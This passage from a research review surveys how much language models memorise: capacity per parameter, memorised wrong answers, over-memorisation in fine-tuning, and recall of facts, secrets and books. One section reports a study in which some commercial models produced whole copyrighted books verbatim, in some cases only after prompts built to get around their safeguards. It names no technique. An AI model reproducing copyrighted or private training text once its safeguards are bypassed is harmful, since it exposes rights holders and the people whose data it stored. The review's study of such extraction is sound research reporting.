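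Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separated memorisation from generalisation by training models on random strings, which contain nothing to generalise. In Tan and colleagues' version, each string has 64 tokens drawn uniformly from 2,048. Each token takes 11 bits, so a string takes 704. If the trained model can encode the string in 100 bits, it must have stored 604 bits about it. For strings the models had not seen, this measure averaged below 0.25 bits, which confirms that the stored bits are specific to the training data.

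As the number of strings grows, the total stored rises and then levels off, and the highest total is the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues estimated it at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They kept this estimate in the version presented at the ICML conference in 2026, retitled *How much can language models memorize?*. Other measurements from 2026 vary widely:

| Measurement | Material | Bits per parameter |
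|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random strings | about 3.6 |
| Tan and colleagues, all weights trained | random strings | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA on a small model | random strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | random facts | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | random bit sequences | 0.5 to 1 |
| Song and Ye | random labels | 0.785 |

Training time accounts for some of the spread. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights, they measured 3.04 bits after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. The studies also differ in their models and in how accurately a model must reproduce an item before the item counts as memorised. All the figures are best read as lower bounds, because each shows only what a model stored under a particular training procedure.

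In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), and tuned the training settings far more thoroughly than earlier studies had. The width it needed, meaning the count of numbers representing each token, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. A model with a width of 19 and just 4,617 parameters outside its token table could learn 49,920 facts.

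The token table holds one vector for each of 16,640 entities and three relations, about 316,000 weights in all, and also serves as the readout. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, far more than the other 4,617 weights could hold even at 32 bits each, so the table, and therefore the readout, must store most of the information. When Basareh and colleagues count all the parameters, their figure levels off at a little over 2 bits per parameter, which is compatible with capacity that grows in proportion to total size.

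### When the data exceed capacity

A model with a billion parameters and a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter can store 3.6 billion bits. If it trains on a trillion tokens, it has less than 0.004 bits of capacity per token, so it cannot memorise most of its training text, though it can memorise a small part completely.

Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity is full. With more data, they store less about individual examples and begin to generalise. Test loss shows double descent, and the shift to generalisation comes at about the point where the data exceed the model's capacity. The 2025 version of the paper called this shift "grokking", a word that more often describes a model that generalises long after it has fitted its training set. The abstract of the 2026 version no longer uses the word.

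A full memory is not a requirement for generalising, however. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number. Some of these models had more than enough capacity to store every training answer, yet they learned the general rule without first memorising the answers. Song and Ye explain this by speed. They measured how many epochs a model needs to fit random labels that fill a fraction f of its capacity, and found roughly

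12.07 · e^(11.1f).

This is about 3,100 epochs at f = 0.5 and about 37 at f = 0.1. A small model may learn the rule before it has time to memorise, while a large one memorises first. The model size at which memorising became faster than learning the rule correlated with the size at which delayed generalisation began, but did not match it exactly. The training answers were all correct, so the experiment doesn't test whether fitted errors do harm.

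Nguyen and colleagues also found that larger models memorise random sequences faster, even though these sequences have no structure to exploit. In their 12-layer models, a sequence ten times as rare as another took only about a fifth as many presentations to memorise, apparently because the model reached it later in training, when it had become better at memorising. Their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, stored some new sequences after a single presentation.

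### Wrong sums in a small transformer

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how a memorised error affects the rest of a model, which capacity figures do not show. They used a task with an exact rule, training a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 additions of two four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the true one, so correct addition could not produce any of its digits. For example, 3012 + 2473 was given as 7143, while the true sum is 5485.

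The model learned the rule first, as image networks tend to do. By step 4,000 it gave the correct sum for nearly all of the corrupted examples, although it had been trained only on wrong answers for them. After step 5,000 it began to output the wrong answers. By the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them and still got almost all of 10,000 new additions right.

Du and colleagues looked for the correct sum inside the trained model by applying the model's own readout to the output of earlier layers, a method called the logit lens. It needs no training, which matters because a trained probe could learn to guess a sum's first digit from the first digits of the two numbers. At layer 2, the readout gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the corrupted examples and the memorised wrong digit for about 10%. One layer later, the figures were close to 0% and 100%. The model still works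 out the correct sum, at least in part, and replaces it near the end. In the earlier example with ten inputs, the signal also favoured the flipped input's true class, but a private weight outweighed it.

A second task tested whether memorisation depends on this computation. The model had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which requires finding the mentor first. It could memorise a wrong answer without this step by attaching the answer directly to the question. But when Du and colleagues removed the mentor's identity from the model's internal states, the model also became worse at recalling the memorised answers, though the drop was smaller than for correct answers to new questions. The model evidently relied on the steps that normally produce correct answers to recall the wrong ones it had memorised.

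They also switched off attention heads in the addition model. Heads that read the thousands digits mattered most for correct sums. The memorised answers depended about equally on those heads and on heads that read the hundreds digits, which have little effect on the first digit of a correct sum. This makes sense if the model needs several digits to recognise a particular corrupted example.

The changes in individual neurons were small and local. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation for 3536 + 4028, which the model had memorised as 6108 instead of 7564, fell from 2.07 to 0.18 during memorisation, while its general pattern stayed the same but became noisier. When Du and colleagues replaced the feed-forward activations with those from before memorisation, the model stopped giving most of the memorised wrong answers, and its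 accuracy on new additions, which memorisation had reduced very slightly, returned to 100%.

This is good evidence that a transformer can fit errors with almost no harm to generalisation, but the conditions were favourable because the task had one exact rule with no rare exceptions and the errors were random. Du and colleagues got similar results with 2% and 10% wrong answers, and expect generalisation to collapse at much higher rates. They used tiny models with no pretraining and tested them only on new examples of the same kind as the training data.

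### Over-memorisation in fine-tuning

Tests on other kinds of data can reveal damage that such a test misses. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. They compared the model after 3 epochs with the same model after 10. By then its perplexity on test solutions had risen several-fold. Perplexity measures how surprising a model finds a text, so the later model found the reference solutions much less likely. Its accuracy on familiar tests had hardly changed:

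| Measure | 3 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (familiar problems) | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| MATH (familiar problems) | 28.9% | 28.5% |
| Average of six unfamiliar tests | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| GSM8K with a harmless opening sentence added | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Variety of wording (higher is more varied) | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Success at recognising training examples (guessing gives 50) | 58.5 | 72.2 |

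Accuracy can stay steady while perplexity rises because a problem has one correct answer but many valid solutions. Training raises the probability of the one solution in the dataset and lowers that of every alternative. After many epochs, the model assigns most of its probability to a few solutions. Most of these still reach the right answer, but sampling several solutions helps less. The earlier model did better whenever Ruan and colleagues sampled three or more solutions per problem and counted a success if any was correct.

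The losses in accuracy are modest. Nearly half of the drop on the six unfamiliar tests comes from one test, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%, and accuracy on another test improved. Variety and privacy changed much more. Ruan and colleagues also found less varied output in two other models, and found that perplexity rose while performance held steady on programming and science questions.

The harm also depends on how engineers choose when to stop training. In one comparison, validation accuracy selected epoch 9 and validation perplexity selected epoch 2. The epoch 9 model was 1.3 points better on familiar problems and 2.7 points worse on unfamiliar ones. Averaging the weight changes from epochs 3 and 10 avoided this trade-off, scoring 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the unfamiliar tests. Another remedy multiplies each token's loss by one minus its predicted probability, which gives less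 weight to tokens the model already predicts with high probability. It kept accuracy on unfamiliar tests at 60.9% after 10 epochs.

These results do not contradict those of Du and colleagues. Ruan and colleagues did not add wrong answers, so their model over-learned particular valid solutions instead of fitting errors. Both studies found that memorisation hardly affects accuracy on familiar problems. *Memory Dial* (2026) reports the same for six model designs, using a training method that increases memorisation directly. Accuracy rose on training examples and stayed stable on unseen ones, and larger models responded more strongly. But Ruan and colleagues also found stable accuracy on unseen examples of the same kind, in a model that had become worse in other ways.

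### Memorised tasks and new tasks

A model can memorise whole tasks as well as single answers. During *in-context learning*, the model continues a pattern from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes the standard test case, in which each task is a linear rule with its own coefficients. The model can use the examples to identify and retrieve a rule that was in its training data, but it has to work out the coefficients of a new rule from the prompt.

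Small models of in-context learning show a trade-off between memorising the training tasks and performing well on new ones. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) explains why a model may first learn the general method and later replace it with a memorised solution. It uses kernels with fixed features, which learn the general method from simple statistics of the training tasks and the memorised solution from more complex ones. Removing the complex statistics from the training tasks substantially delayed memorisation in real transformers too.

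In practice, however, larger models reproduce their pretraining tasks more faithfully and also do better on new tasks. *In-Context Benign Overfitting* (ICLR 2026) gives this pattern its name and proves that it can occur in a minimal linear model where the learner must also select the relevant features. The trade-off in the standard version is therefore not a general law. The parallel with benign overfitting is loose, though, because the memorised tasks are correct and useful. The result suggests that storing more need not weaken general ability, but it provides little evidence about stored errors.

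### Facts, secrets and books

Some memorisation is necessary, since a model that stored no specific facts could not name the capital of France. The long-tail argument applies especially to facts that appear only a few times in the training data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses factual recall to estimate undisclosed model sizes, on the grounds that each fact takes up a fairly constant number of bits.

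The same ability lets a model repeat private or copyrighted text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering large amounts of copyrighted text from four commercial models released in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when asked, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 first needed prompts designed to get around their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced four whole books almost word for word. A large model has enough capacity to store whole books. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a book of 100,000 tokens contains at most about 1.7 million bits, and a model with 70 billion parameters could store about 250 billion bits.

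Researchers disagree about how well some tests measure this recall. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another study from 2026, fine-tuned commercial models and reported that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts any match of five consecutive words, whereas the usual standard is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Short matches are much more likely to occur by chance. Roughly, if a model that has never seen a text guesses each token correctly with probability 1/4, it reproduces 50 tokens with probability 2^−100, but seven tokens, or about five words, with probability 1 in 16,000. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* drew 100 outputs for every excerpt and compared each with the entire book, so some short matches would occur by chance. Its prompts also contained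 detailed summaries of the excerpts, which could make matches more likely.

Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real memorisation, and thinks fine-tuning could plausibly reveal much more. But Cooper objects that the study has no control with text the models cannot have memorised, so nobody can tell how much of the headline figure is real memorisation.

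The training loss does not distinguish useful facts from secrets and errors. "The code of user80400 is 49" and "the capital of France is Paris" are both associations that no general rule predicts. Du and colleagues warn that suppressing memorisation could also damage reasoning, because the two share much of the same mechanism. In their addition task, however, restoring the earlier activations removed most of the errors without lowering accuracy on new sums.

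How much a model memorises can depend on the training method. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned the same adapter in two ways, once on written answers and once with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers that it produces itself. On three-digit additions both methods reached about 94% accuracy or slightly more, but the adapter stored about 193 bits specific to the 2,000 training examples when trained on written answers, and about 57 when trained with reinforcement learning. They also planted secret codes in the training data of another task. The adapter trained on written answers stored 92% of the information in two-digit codes. The one trained with reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never guessed a code and so was almost never rewarded for one. The same obstacle would presumably prevent a model from learning new facts through reinforcement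 learning.

Private details have some protection because they may appear only once in the training data, whereas useful facts tend to recur. An eight-digit secret carries 26.4 bits, and training on written answers stored 4.5 of them when the secret appeared once, 18.9 when it appeared four times and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times. If larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a secret, as Nguyen and colleagues found for random sequences, this protection will weaken as models grow.
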